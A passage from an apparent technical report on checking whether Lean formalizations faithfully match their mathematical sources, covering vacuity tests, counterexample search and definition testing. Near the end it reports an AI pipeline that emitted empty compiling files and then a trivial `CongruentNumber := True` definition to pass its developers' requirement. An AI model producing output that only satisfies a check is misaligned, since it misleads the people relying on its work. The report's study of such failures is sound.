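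Readers also disagree when a condition is part of a variable's type. An author can write "n is at least 2" as a hypothesis, or give n a type that contains only the natural numbers from 2 up. Both versions make the same claim, but a reader who looks only for a hypothesis will report the second as incomplete. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automatic checks raised such false alarms because they did not account for a variable's type allowing only positive numbers. A condition may also be inside a structure, a Lean definition that bundles an object with its required properties (Qiu and colleagues). Looking up the definitions usually settles these disputes.

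It is harder to decide whether a formal statement should include a textbook's general conventions. Axler assumes finite dimension throughout the chapters on operators, and one exercise there asks for a proof that normal operators on complex inner-product spaces always have square roots. The Lean version adds finite dimension as a hypothesis. The experts accepted this, but Zhao and colleagues reject it because the exercise itself contains no such condition. The checklist in *CriticLean* (2025), by contrast, has reviewers check that common implicit conditions have been added.

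*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses another exercise from the same book, where the Lean version covers only complex vector spaces. ProofNet's creators published the Lean version as correct, but the experts behind a revised edition rejected it because Axler's F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A reader who sees only the exercise cannot tell which verdict is right.

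In the remaining cases, the formal statement is equivalent to its source, but proving this takes work. In one example, the source describes ten numbers in which each term from the third on follows a recurrence, a rule for computing it from earlier terms. The Lean version describes an infinite sequence that follows the recurrence everywhere. To show that the two are equivalent, one has to argue that any ten such numbers extend to an infinite sequence. *FormalRx* (2026) instructs its evaluator to treat logically equivalent statements as the same claim. Zhao and colleagues object that this would require an arbitrary limit on the length of the connecting proof. Without a limit, all proved theorems would count as the same claim.

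Their alternative is to treat such a statement as altered. To keep it in a project, someone must write a second formal statement closer to the source and prove in Lean that the first implies the second.

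## Statements that are true because their hypotheses cannot hold

A formal statement can be so much weaker than its source that proving it establishes nothing. This happens when its hypotheses contradict each other. A statement is vacuous if its hypotheses can never all hold, and it is then true whatever it concludes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a small example, a theorem about an integer x that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0. Any conclusion C follows in three lines:

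1. Since x < 0, at least one of "x < 0" and C is true.
2. Since x > 0, "x < 0" is not true.
3. So C is true.

If a theorem assumes that an integer is both negative and positive, its conclusion can be anything, including the Goldbach conjecture or 1 = 2. A Lean proof of such a theorem usually uses the hypotheses to derive `False`, a proposition that has no proof, and then applies the rule that `False` implies everything. The kernel accepts the proof because it is valid. The theorem is still useless, because no integer satisfies its hypotheses and so it can never be applied.

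### Vacuous and trivial statements

A statement is trivial if its conclusion holds without the hypotheses. The extreme value theorem with its quantifiers reversed, discussed earlier, is trivial but not vacuous, since many continuous functions on compact sets satisfy its hypotheses. Repairing a vacuous statement requires changing its hypotheses, while a trivial one usually needs a different conclusion.

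The literature does not always distinguish vacuous statements from trivial ones. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems in Lean, includes a list of eleven suspicious patterns. One is the "vacuous existential", such as `∃ x, True`, which asserts that something exists but places no condition on it. In this report's terms, that statement is trivial.

A very short proof is weak evidence of either fault, because some faithful statements follow directly from the definitions. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, checked whether Lean's simplest proof methods could prove each statement in two collections that came without proofs. The check flagged 27 statements, and 13 of those were false alarms.

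### Three tests for vacuity

| Test | What success proves | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Derive `False` from the hypotheses alone | The statement is vacuous. | The prover may have been too weak to find the contradiction. |
| Replace the conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and recheck the proof | The statement is vacuous. | The hypotheses may contradict each other in a way this proof does not use. |
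| Exhibit an object that satisfies every hypothesis | The statement is not vacuous. | A suitable object may exist that nobody has found. |

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) built training data by having a model translate 869,659 mathematics problems into Lean. They then replaced each statement's conclusion with `False` and discarded the statement if their prover could prove the result. One discarded statement assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and concluded that a certain angle is 5π/3. Setting z = 1 gives 1 = −1. Changing "every" to "some" would not have helped, because z² = −1 gives z³ = −z, so z³ = −1 would require z = 1, which contradicts z² = −1. This filter and another for quality left 712,073 statements, which could still include vacuous ones whose contradictions were too hard for the prover to derive.

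The arbitrary-conclusion test needs a finished proof. The tester replaces the conclusion with a proposition Q that has no known properties and runs the same proof again. If it still compiles, without `sorry` or added axioms, the hypotheses imply every proposition, including `False`. The test takes little work, but it can detect only a contradiction that the proof uses. Suppose a theorem assumes x < 0 and x > 0 and concludes that x² ≥ 0, and its proof uses the fact that squares are never negative. The theorem is vacuous, but the test misses this because the proof fails for Q.

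Mei and Douglas planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements, and their vacuity check flagged none of them. This is unsurprising because each statement had either no proof to rerun or the proof of the original theorem, which would not use the planted contradiction. A language model flagged all 20 by comparing back-translations (the formal statements turned back into English) with the source.

Exhibiting an object means proving in Lean that something satisfies all the hypotheses at once. This rules out vacuity but does not make the statement faithful, and a degenerate example gives little assurance. One competition problem concerns positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < ... < aₙ, with the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁. The Lean version instead has a strictly increasing list a₀, ..., aₙ and assumes aₙ = a₀. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call these premises contradictory, but in the version they print,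 n can be 0, and a list with a single number satisfies both. The statement is therefore not strictly vacuous, but no list the problem is about satisfies its hypotheses. A tester should look for a typical example rather than the smallest one to catch such errors.

Contradictory hypotheses also make every answer to a question provable. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, trained a prover to look for two different provable answers to the same formal statement. If the source problem has only one answer, finding two shows that the statement is unfaithful, though not necessarily vacuous. In their example, children share 12 candies and get 4 each, so there are 3 children. The Lean version contains no contradiction, but its conclusion requires only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 are provable.

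### A minimal period that no word can have

CombiBench is a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. One, from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, is about an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b. The minimal period N of W is greater than 2ⁿ, where n is a positive integer. The task is to prove that at least n finite words U are "ubiquitous", meaning that aU, bU, Ua and Ub all appear in W.

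An early Lean version expressed minimality as follows:

- Shifting W by N places leaves it unchanged.
- For every natural number N′ < N, shifting W by N′ places changes it.

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it. Since N is greater than 2ⁿ, it is positive, so the second condition includes the case N′ = 0, which makes it false for every word. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives `False` this way in a few lines, without mentioning ubiquitous words. Requiring 0 < N′ repairs the statement.

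Trying an example would also have exposed the mistake. For n = 1, the word that repeats aab has minimal period 3 and satisfies the conditions in the problem. In Lean, the first condition holds for this word, and the second holds for N′ = 1 and N′ = 2 but fails at N′ = 0, which is where the error is.

### The zeros of a Fresnel integral

Finding the contradiction in the next case takes nontrivial mathematics. Mei and Douglas have been formalizing the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online reference work on special functions. Equation 7.13.5 describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z) in the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The library lists the zeros in order of increasing absolute value. For large n, the real part of the nth zero is close to λ = √(4n − 1), and the imaginary part is close to ln(πλ)/(πλ), which tends to 0.

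The Lean version assumed a sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, ... with these properties:

- Every term is a zero of C in the first quadrant.
- Every zero of C in the first quadrant appears in the sequence.
- The real parts are strictly increasing.

No sequence satisfies all three assumptions, though each looks reasonable. The zeros of C are symmetric about the line y = x, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is too. The formula puts the 100th zero near 19.97 + 0.07i, so there is another zero near 0.07 + 19.97i. Further out, the mirror images have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. But in a sequence with increasing real parts, z₀ must be the zero with the smallest real part, and no such zero exists.

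The theorem nevertheless had a proof that compiled, and a language model judged its back-translation faithful. Someone reviewing the proof noticed the contradiction, which led Mei and Douglas to add a vacuity check to their combined checking method. Of the methods they compared, only this check flags the statement.

They trace the error to the use of real parts where the source has absolute values. Correcting that alone would not be enough, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list cannot contain both. Allowing ties would remove the contradiction but make the conclusion false, since half of the zeros would have real parts near 0 instead of near √(4n − 1). A correct version must restrict the list to zeros whose real part is larger than their imaginary part. The approximations imply this restriction, but it is missing from the library's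 sentence about "the first quadrant".

### When the hypotheses are published theorems

In large projects, vacuity can come from definitions or from results assumed without proof. *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves part of a conjecture that classifies certain curved spaces, the positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds. Its partial Lean formalization has about 240,000 lines and around 500 new definitions. It takes up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses, because Mathlib lacks much of the geometry needed to prove them.

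The team considers vacuity the most important fault that successful compilation cannot rule out. It could arise if the definitions describe no manifold at all, or if one of the borrowed results assumed as hypotheses is false as formalized and so can never be proved. Building an example in Lean would rule out the first possibility. The obvious candidates are the Wolf spaces, the only known manifolds of this kind, but the team has not yet built one. It ranks building an example above reducing the number of borrowed results.

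The team gave an AI agent several hours to look for false statements among the 48 borrowed results that the formalization then relied on. The agent tried to refute one of them or to prove the conjecture in a higher dimension than the team thought reachable. It did not prove the higher-dimensional case, but it found two borrowed results that were wrong. One matched a source that was mistaken, and the other did not match its source. The team fixed both, then shortened the list by proving other borrowed results in Lean.

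Daura Serrano and colleagues note that deriving a formal contradiction from either error would have been hard, so a test that only tries to derive `False` could easily have missed both. They call their remaining evidence against vacuity indirect. Part of it is that the Lean proof closely follows the ordinary proof, which would be surprising if the concepts were badly wrong. This is reasonable evidence, but constructing a single Wolf space in Lean would provide stronger evidence.

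### Vacuity in hardware verification

Engineers who verify computer hardware met this problem decades earlier. A model checker is a program that tests whether a circuit design satisfies a specification, such as "every request is eventually granted". A circuit that never issues a request passes this specification vacuously. In 1997 Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

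They called a specification vacuous if some part of it could be replaced by any other formula without changing the result. If that part is the conclusion, this is the idea behind the arbitrary-conclusion test for Lean. If it is the hypothesis, the specification is trivial in the sense used above, so the engineers' term covers both cases. Kupferman and Vardi later extended the method to CTL*, a more expressive logic. They also look for an "interesting witness", a run of the system that satisfies the specification non-vacuously, which plays the same role as an example that satisfies a theorem's hypotheses.

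Later experience was less clear-cut than IBM's. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem.

### A vacuous theorem can be faithful

Mathematics has harmless vacuity too. A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. In mid-2026 nobody knew whether an odd perfect number exists, but there are many theorems about them. *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers* (2026) cites one that says they are all greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. In Lean, this could read:

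`∀ n : ℕ, Odd n → Nat.Perfect n → 10^1500 < n`

If there are no odd perfect numbers, this statement is vacuous, but it is still faithful because the source is vacuous for the same reason. Authors sometimes acknowledge that a theorem may be vacuous. The main theorem of *Every quasiperfect number has at least eight distinct prime factors* (2026), which concerns numbers n whose divisors, including n itself, add up to 2n + 1, includes the words "if one exists".

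Proofs by contradiction routinely produce theorems whose hypotheses cannot hold. Daura Serrano and colleagues prove that any counterexample to their conjecture has very little symmetry if its dimension is the smallest possible. They then use this to show that there are no counterexamples in the dimensions they cover. The theorem is therefore vacuous in those dimensions, but it is still an essential step in the proof.

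Vacuity is evidence of misformalization, but not proof. To be sure, a reader has to look for an example that satisfies the source's own conditions. The repeating word aab satisfies those of the CombiBench problem, so the contradiction in the Lean hypotheses shows that the translation is wrong. By contrast, no odd perfect number is known. A prover that derived `False` from `Odd n` and `Nat.Perfect n` would have solved a famous problem, but an automatic filter like DeepSeek-Prover's would discard the statement as defective.

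### Why no general test can exist

No algorithm can correctly tell, for every theorem, whether it is vacuous. Such an algorithm would have to settle whether odd perfect numbers exist. It could also determine whether any computer program P eventually stops, because we can write a theorem about a natural number k with the hypothesis "P stops after exactly k steps", and this theorem is vacuous exactly when P never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

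Searching in parallel for a contradiction and an example does not solve the problem. If P stops, the search for an example eventually finds the right k, but if P never stops, Lean's axioms may not be enough to prove it. In that case, both searches run forever.

Complete tests exist for restricted kinds of hypotheses. A model checker can settle vacuity for a circuit because the circuit has finitely many states. A decision procedure can also always determine whether linear equations and inequalities between integers, such as x < 0 and x > 0, contradict each other. The checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built relies on Lean's tactics for linear arithmetic and simplification, and simplification alone can prove that shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Such tactics are far too weak to find the contradiction about Fresnel zeros, which depends on how the zeros behave far from the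 origin.

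## Searching for counterexamples and unintended solutions

A counterexample is a choice of values that satisfies every hypothesis of a statement but makes its conclusion false. Vacuous statements have none, because nothing satisfies their hypotheses. A false theorem always has one, though it may be hard to find. Finding it proves that the formal statement is false, but not whether the translation or the source is to blame. Three steps usually settle that:

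1. Restate the counterexample in the source's terms and check the source's hypotheses, including conventions its readers would assume. If one fails, the translation lost a hypothesis or used the wrong type. The Olympiad problem about 997 points, whose Lean version let the points coincide, is a case of this.
2. If the hypotheses hold, work out the source's conclusion in ordinary mathematics. If it is true, the Lean version expresses something else, often because of truncated subtraction or rounded division.
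3. If the conclusion is false too, the source is false as written, and a faithful translation of it has to be false as well.

### From a false statement to its repair

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a Lean version of a problem about the quantity P = t² − 12t + 180, where t is a day from 1 to 6. The task is to find the day when P = 160, and the answer is day 2. The Lean version makes t a natural number and states that P = 160 exactly when t = 2. There are only six days to try:

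| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, ordinary arithmetic | 169 | 160 | 153 | 148 | 145 | 144 |
| P, Lean's natural numbers | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

On all six days 12t is larger than t², so Lean computes t² − 12t as 0. The counterexample is t = 2, where "t = 2" is true but "P = 160" is false. The statement holds on the other days because both equations are false.

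Day 2 satisfies the source's hypotheses, and ordinary arithmetic gives P = 160 there, so the error is in the translation. Declaring t as an integer fixes it. Checking the six values again then proves the statement, because there are no other cases. Writing t² + 180 − 12t would also work, since t² + 180 is always larger than 12t, but a later editor could easily undo that fix by reordering the terms.

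### Random testing

When the variables have too many values to try them all, a program can try a random sample. The Haskell library QuickCheck works this way. Isabelle has a similar tool called Quickcheck, and Lean has Plausible, a port of the Haskell library. According to Plausible's *Testable Class*, the tool generates values for the variables, discards those that violate a hypothesis and evaluates the conclusion for the rest. When the conclusion fails, the tool looks for smaller values that also fail, to make the counterexample easier to read. In an example from Reservoir's *Plausible*, the tool uses the arrays [0] and [1] to refute the claim that any two arrays of the same size are equal.

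Each counterexample Plausible finds comes with a Lean proof that the statement is false, so it never reports a true statement as false. But Plausible must be able to generate values of every type involved and decide whether each hypothesis and conclusion holds for them. It can do this for inequalities between natural numbers, but not for much of analysis, because no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary real numbers are equal. Sampling also cannot refute a claim that something exists in an infinite set, since the right object may lie outside the sample.

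Restrictive hypotheses are another obstacle. Only four numbers below 10,000 are perfect, so when testing a theorem about perfect numbers, Plausible would discard nearly every value it generated and eventually stop searching. Reservoir's *Specimen* describes a companion tool that automatically builds generators for properties defined by rules, which helps with some such hypotheses.

Random testing also misses rare counterexamples. If the 997 points are chosen at random, they almost certainly have 496,506 different midpoints, far more than the 1991 the problem asks for, so the faulty Lean version would pass every test. A tester should add degenerate cases by hand, such as zero, the empty set and coinciding points.

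Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checker instead tries small cases systematically, such as all integers from −10 to 10. It found counterexamples to 55 of the 5,560 statements in FormalMath and to 5 of the 371 in ProofNet. Such a search misses many mistakes. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, reviewed ProofNet by hand and found mistakes in 118 entries.

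### Finite model search

Random values are little use for theorems about groups, because a random multiplication table almost never satisfies the group laws. A model finder builds a suitable table instead. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, translates the hypotheses and the negated conclusion into a simpler logic and passes the result to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values meeting a list of constraints.

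Suppose a translator drops "commutative" from a theorem, so the formal statement becomes that xy = yx in every group. To look for a counterexample with n elements, a solver can use one true-or-false variable for each triple (x, y, z), which is true when xy = z. The constraints are the group laws and the requirement that some x and y have xy ≠ yx. No solution exists for n from 1 to 5, because all groups that small are commutative. For n = 6 there are 216 variables, and the solver finds the multiplication table for the symmetries of an equilateral triangle.

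Searching finite models misses counterexamples that are infinite or larger than the sizes tried. For example, every one-to-one function from a finite set to itself reaches every element of the set. If a translator drops "finite", the function n ↦ n + 1 on the natural numbers refutes the statement, but no finite model does.

Counterexample search is harder to support in Lean than in Isabelle because Lean's types can depend on values, which complicates translation for the solver. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention Chako, a recent tool that connects Lean to the model finder Nunchaku.

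### Asking a prover for the negation

A prover can look for a proof that the statement is false. If the prover is strong enough, this works for statements about real numbers, continuous functions and infinite sets. The negation of "for every x, if H then C" is "there is an x for which H holds and C does not". *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover whose instructions allow it to disprove a theorem by proving the negation of the whole statement, with every variable and hypothesis inside the negation.

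Negating only the conclusion causes two problems. It turns "every prime is odd" into "no prime is odd", which is also false, so the prover cannot refute the original. And if the hypotheses contradict each other, "if H then not C" is provable, so the prover appears to have refuted the original even though it is vacuously true.

A proof of the full negation is conclusive. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports one for a flawed Lean statement about four primes that add up to 190. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the test is inconclusive.

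Earlier data pipelines also used negation, but to produce training data. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, turned unfinished steps from failed proofs into new exercises for their prover. Some of these were false, so they added the negation of each one to the training data. They also used a language model to discard false statements and kept the negations. This is sensible for training a prover, which can learn from any true theorem, but the negation of a misformalization is not a translation of the source. The same paper reports that people checked a sample from an older machine-translated dataset and found that over 80 percent of the problems provers had not solved were formalized incorrectly.

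### Numerical checks

A program can test an identity between functions by evaluating both sides at sampled points and comparing the results. Mei and Douglas built a check of this kind for their formalization of the NIST library. It translates the Lean statement into calls to mpmath, a Python library for high-precision arithmetic, and maps each special function to one fixed mpmath counterpart. For an exact identity, the program checks that the difference between the two sides is close to zero. For an approximation that improves as a variable grows, it checks the ratio of the two sides or the rate at which they converge.

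One identity in the library is Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), where Γ is the gamma function. Suppose a translator squares the sine. At s = 1/2 the sine is 1, so both sides still equal π and the error goes unnoticed. At s = 1/4 the left side is about 4.44 and the right side is about 6.28.

The check cannot handle definitions, limits or infinite sums. It misses errors at isolated points that the sample happens to avoid. It also passes any true identity, even one that covers a smaller domain than the source. A wrong link between a Lean function and its mpmath counterpart can cause a false alarm, because a numerical mismatch, unlike a counterexample from Plausible, is not a Lean proof. In RLM25, a collection of statements from research projects, four of the 12 flags were false alarms of this kind.

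The check did better on other collections. In ProofNet, all 85 statements it flagged were already labeled incorrect. It also flagged 76 of the machine-written statements in *Beyond Compilation*, including 41 that had been labeled correct. Expert review found real defects in all 41, and most of these defects were in the source.

One of those sources claims that if f is differentiable on a neighborhood of the closed unit disk in the complex plane and f(0) ≠ 0, then there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z in the disk,

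|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹.

The function f(z) = eᶻ satisfies the hypotheses. For m = 1 the sum is 1 + z, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails when 0 < |z| < 1/C. The Lean version matches the source, so the third step above applies. All the language-model judges that Mei and Douglas tested accepted the translation, which was correct, but this did not reveal that the source is false. The author probably meant f(z)/f(0) where the formula has 1, which would make the claim true.

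### Statements that are true but too weak

A search for counterexamples cannot expose a statement that is true but weaker than its source. A tester can instead alter the statement so that it should become false, and check whether it is still provable. Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture fails this test. Changing "even" to "odd" in the conjecture should make it false, because no odd number is the sum of two odd primes. But the Lean version requires only that p + q − n = 0 in the natural numbers, and p = q = 3 still works for every odd n from 7 up. The statement is provable whether n is even or odd, so it cannot express Goldbach's conjecture.

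Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) use altered sources to test translation systems in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model make an invalid version of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. The prover can establish two kinds of failure: error induction, where a valid step becomes a false formal statement, and silent correction, where an invalid step becomes a true one.

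One step assumed 3ˣ = 5 and correctly derived 45, which the test changed to 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate into Lean, made x a real number in the original step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered statement was vacuously true and therefore provable. Kimina's translation of the original step was not at fault, so the test measures how reliable a system is rather than whether a particular statement is faithful.

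All four specialized translators had high rates of silent correction. Goedel translated valid steps best among them but was also the most prone to silent correction. Four general-purpose models did this less often. Cornish and colleagues combine both kinds of failure and invalid Lean outputs into a lower bound on each system's rate of unfaithful translation. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Goedel on all four sets of problems.

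The test depends on the alterations making the steps invalid, and three language models judged that they did in 97.8 percent of cases. Simple rules for altering steps are less reliable, since they can change "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which is still true. A translator could also get a perfect score without being faithful, by turning every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1.

For problems that ask for a single answer, a simpler alteration is to change that answer. The earlier candy problem, where Lean accepted both 3 and 6, comes from such a test by Lin and colleagues. They used 626 competition and textbook-style problems with one answer each. Three openly available models translated the problems into Lean, and a program replaced the answer in each translation with a blank. The prover then received eight candidate answers, seven of them wrong, and the test flagged every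 translation for which Lean accepted proofs of two different answers.

In the main experiment, Lean accepted at least one answer for 46 percent of the translations and two different answers for 5.4 percent. The test can flag a translation only after the prover has succeeded, so the fairer figure is about 12 percent of the translations with a proof. Further runs brought the total to 225 flagged translations, or 6.1 percent of all translations. Two language models, asked separately whether the flagged translations were faithful, agreed that 187 were not and that 17 were. Both changed their verdicts on the 17 after being told that Lean had accepted two answers. This is weak evidence because the question hinted at the problem, but the test does not rely on it. For translations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, the test flagged 1.8 percent of the problems.

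Many errors leave a problem with exactly one answer, but the wrong one. The faulty Lean version of the problem about 1/2 < n/9 has the single answer 9 instead of 5, so it would pass the unique-answer test. A search for counterexamples to the claim that the answer is 5 would catch the error.

Specifications of computer programs can also be too weak, accepting outputs their authors meant to exclude. Feng and Sergey (2026), in *Proofs and Intuitions*, report that random testing detected this fault in 10 percent of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. Sergey says in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* that people had written and published those specifications.

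## Testing definitions by proving what should follow from them

A wrong definition does more damage than a false or trivial theorem because it changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and those theorems still read correctly. In a 2024 discussion on Lean's public chat forum, one user illustrated this with a file that defines `GoldbachConjecture` as 1 + 1 = 2 and then proves `GoldbachConjecture`. Anyone would notice this, but the same fault can be buried several definitions deep. Feng and colleagues warn that such errors spread to later results and can make whole sections of a formal theory unusable.

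The forum user's advice was to prove many facts that ought to hold if the definition is right.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose an author defines the greatest common divisor gcd(a, b) of two natural numbers. Four kinds of test are available, from weakest to strongest.

One way to test a definition is to prove specific examples. Trying to prove that gcd(12, 18) = 6 exposes a definition that takes the smallest common divisor, which would give 1. It does not expose a definition that multiplies the primes the two numbers share, since 2 · 3 is also 6. That error shows up in gcd(4, 8), where the definition gives 2 instead of 4. A definition of a property also needs non-examples. The faulty definition of "prime" discussed earlier, which admits every number from 2 up, passes for 2, 3, 5 and 7 and fails only when someone tries to prove that 4 is not prime.

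A definition of gcd can be tested by proving basic properties that should hold for all numbers: gcd(a, b) equals gcd(b, a), it divides both a and b, and gcd(a, a) = a. The product of shared primes fails the third property at a = 4, where it gives 2. But a wrong definition can have all three properties. One example picks the largest common divisor among the numbers from 0 up to the smaller of a and b, and returns 1 if there is none. It gives gcd(12, 0) = 1, but the correct value is 12, because every number divides 0.

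**Agreement with a second definition.** Euclid's algorithm repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b until the second number is 0, then returns the first. For (12, 0) it returns 12 immediately, so the author cannot prove the two definitions agree. A successful proof is good evidence if different people wrote the definitions, because a single author who believes gcd(12, 0) is 1 might build that mistake into both.

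**A characterization.** This is a theorem that only one object has the stated properties. For the gcd, two properties are enough:

1. gcd(a, b) divides a and b.
2. Every number that divides both a and b also divides gcd(a, b).

If functions g and h both have these properties, then g(a, b) is a common divisor of a and b, so it divides h(a, b). By the same argument, h(a, b) divides g(a, b). Two natural numbers that divide each other are equal, so g(a, b) = h(a, b). Once Lean has checked that the author's function has both properties, a reader can ignore how the author defined it, but still has to check the statements of the two properties and the definition of "divides".

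Choosing the properties can introduce errors. In the 2019 statement of the classification of finite simple groups, van Doorn described the Leech lattice, a highly symmetric arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, by three conditions and had Lean pick any object that satisfies them. Without the condition on the shortest vectors, 24 lattices would have qualified, with no way to tell which one Lean had picked. Van Doorn warns against specifying too little or too much. If the conditions are too strict, nothing satisfies them. An existence proof would rule this out, but van Doorn's file omits such proofs.

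### How the Liquid Tensor Experiment opened its definitions to outsiders

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was a response to the mathematician Peter Scholze's challenge to check in Lean a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem is that certain groups, written Extⁱ(M, V), are zero for every i ≥ 1. Commelin and Topaz led the project, which finished in July 2022, and describe it in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023).

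A theorem that something is zero is especially vulnerable to a bad definition. If Ext were zero by definition, the proof would be trivial. According to the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*, the team joked after finishing that it might have "accidentally" done exactly this. It then added a folder of short Lean files, written for mathematicians with little experience of Lean, that test each ingredient of the theorem. All four kinds of test appear there:

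| Kind of test | What the team proved in Lean |
|---|---|
| Example | Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n for every n except 0. |
| Basic property | In a p-Banach space, multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its norm by \|a\|ᵖ. |
| Second definition | The space of measures in the theorem is isomorphic to one built from Radon measures, a standard notion in analysis. |
| Characterization | The real numbers are an ordered field in which every non-empty bounded set has a least upper bound, and any two such fields are isomorphic in exactly one way. |

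The Ext example is a first exercise for students. Ext¹(A, B) classifies the ways to build a larger commutative group out of A and B. When both are ℤ/2, the group with two elements, there are two ways, one giving ℤ/4 and the other giving the group of pairs of elements of ℤ/2. So Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ/2) has two elements, and a definition that always gave zero would fail the test.

That example concerns ordinary groups, while the theorem is about condensed abelian groups. If a mistake in the definition made every condensed abelian group trivial, the theorem would again be worthless, and the example would not reveal the mistake. Another file rules this out by proving that the condensed group built from V consists of continuous functions into V, so it is nonzero whenever V is.

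The team also proved that Ext is a universal δ-functor, a property that determines it up to isomorphism. Mathlib had no definition of δ-functors at the time, so the project wrote its own, and a skeptical reader has to check that definition too.

Commelin and Topaz call this reasoning abductive, meaning that a reader accepts the definition because its being right is the simplest explanation of all the test results. They cite the "duck test", by which something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. They don't claim that such tests prove a definition correct. The tests give people much less to read, since the theorem depends on several thousand definitions, most of them in Mathlib, and the example files are far shorter.

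### Wrong definitions in Formal Conjectures and elsewhere

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection now asks contributors who introduce a definition to include proved tests of it. The collection's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop basic facts about a definition, which together make up 36 percent of the collection. About 98 percent of both kinds have proofs. Lean can settle many of them automatically by computation.

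The paper also includes definitions that contributors had to correct. `HasOddCoeffs` was meant to single out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i, but all coefficients above a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Trying to prove that 1 + x satisfies it would have exposed the mistake.

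The error in `HasPolynomialGrowth` is subtler. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in n steps from a finite set of generators is at most C · nᵈ, for some constants C and d. The faulty version required this for n = 0 as well. In zero steps one can reach one element, the identity, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. When d = 0, the bound is the constant C, so only finite groups qualify. The integers are a good test case. They should have polynomial growth, because n steps of size 1 reach 2n + 1 numbers, which is at most 3n from n = 1 on, but they fail the faulty definition because they are infinite.

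A third contributor used a sound definition that did not fit the problem. The problem, from Erdős, is whether a group can be split into non-overlapping cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. The Lean version used the general notion `Partition`, which for subgroups requires only that the parts generate the group, not that they cover it. In arithmetic modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} together generate the whole group, but neither contains 1 or 5. The correction introduced a definition that requires the parts to cover the group.

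*Formal Conjectures* credits human reviewers, outside mathematicians and the prover AlphaProof with finding errors, but does not say which of them found these three. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and refute the collection's statements. If it refutes an easy special case known to be true, a definition is probably wrong.

Mathlib's definitions can also surprise readers without being wrong. For example, its integral is 0 whenever the integral of the function's absolute value is infinite. Calculus books give the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity as π/2, but Mathlib's is 0. Xu and colleagues guard against such misreadings by giving their judge, a language model that assesses faithfulness, the Mathlib definition of each name in a statement. They tell the judge to go by that definition, "not by how its name sounds".

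Definitions written by AI systems can be much cruder. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a pipeline that at first produced five files, all of which were empty and compiled. After its developers required at least one real declaration, it produced `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all rational, such as 6, the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Testing the definition on any example would have exposed the error, because the definition takes no number as input, so `CongruentNumber 6` does not compile.

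Examples cannot reveal everything that a definition leaves out. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of a textbook that AI agents had translated into Lean, found a definition that introduces three quantities in the book but only one in Lean. Every test of that one quantity could succeed, and only a comparison with the book shows that the other two are missing. The agents had also restricted two other definitions to explicit methods, a class of numerical methods, but one example of a method outside that class would have revealed the change.

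### An expert review of an agent's definitions

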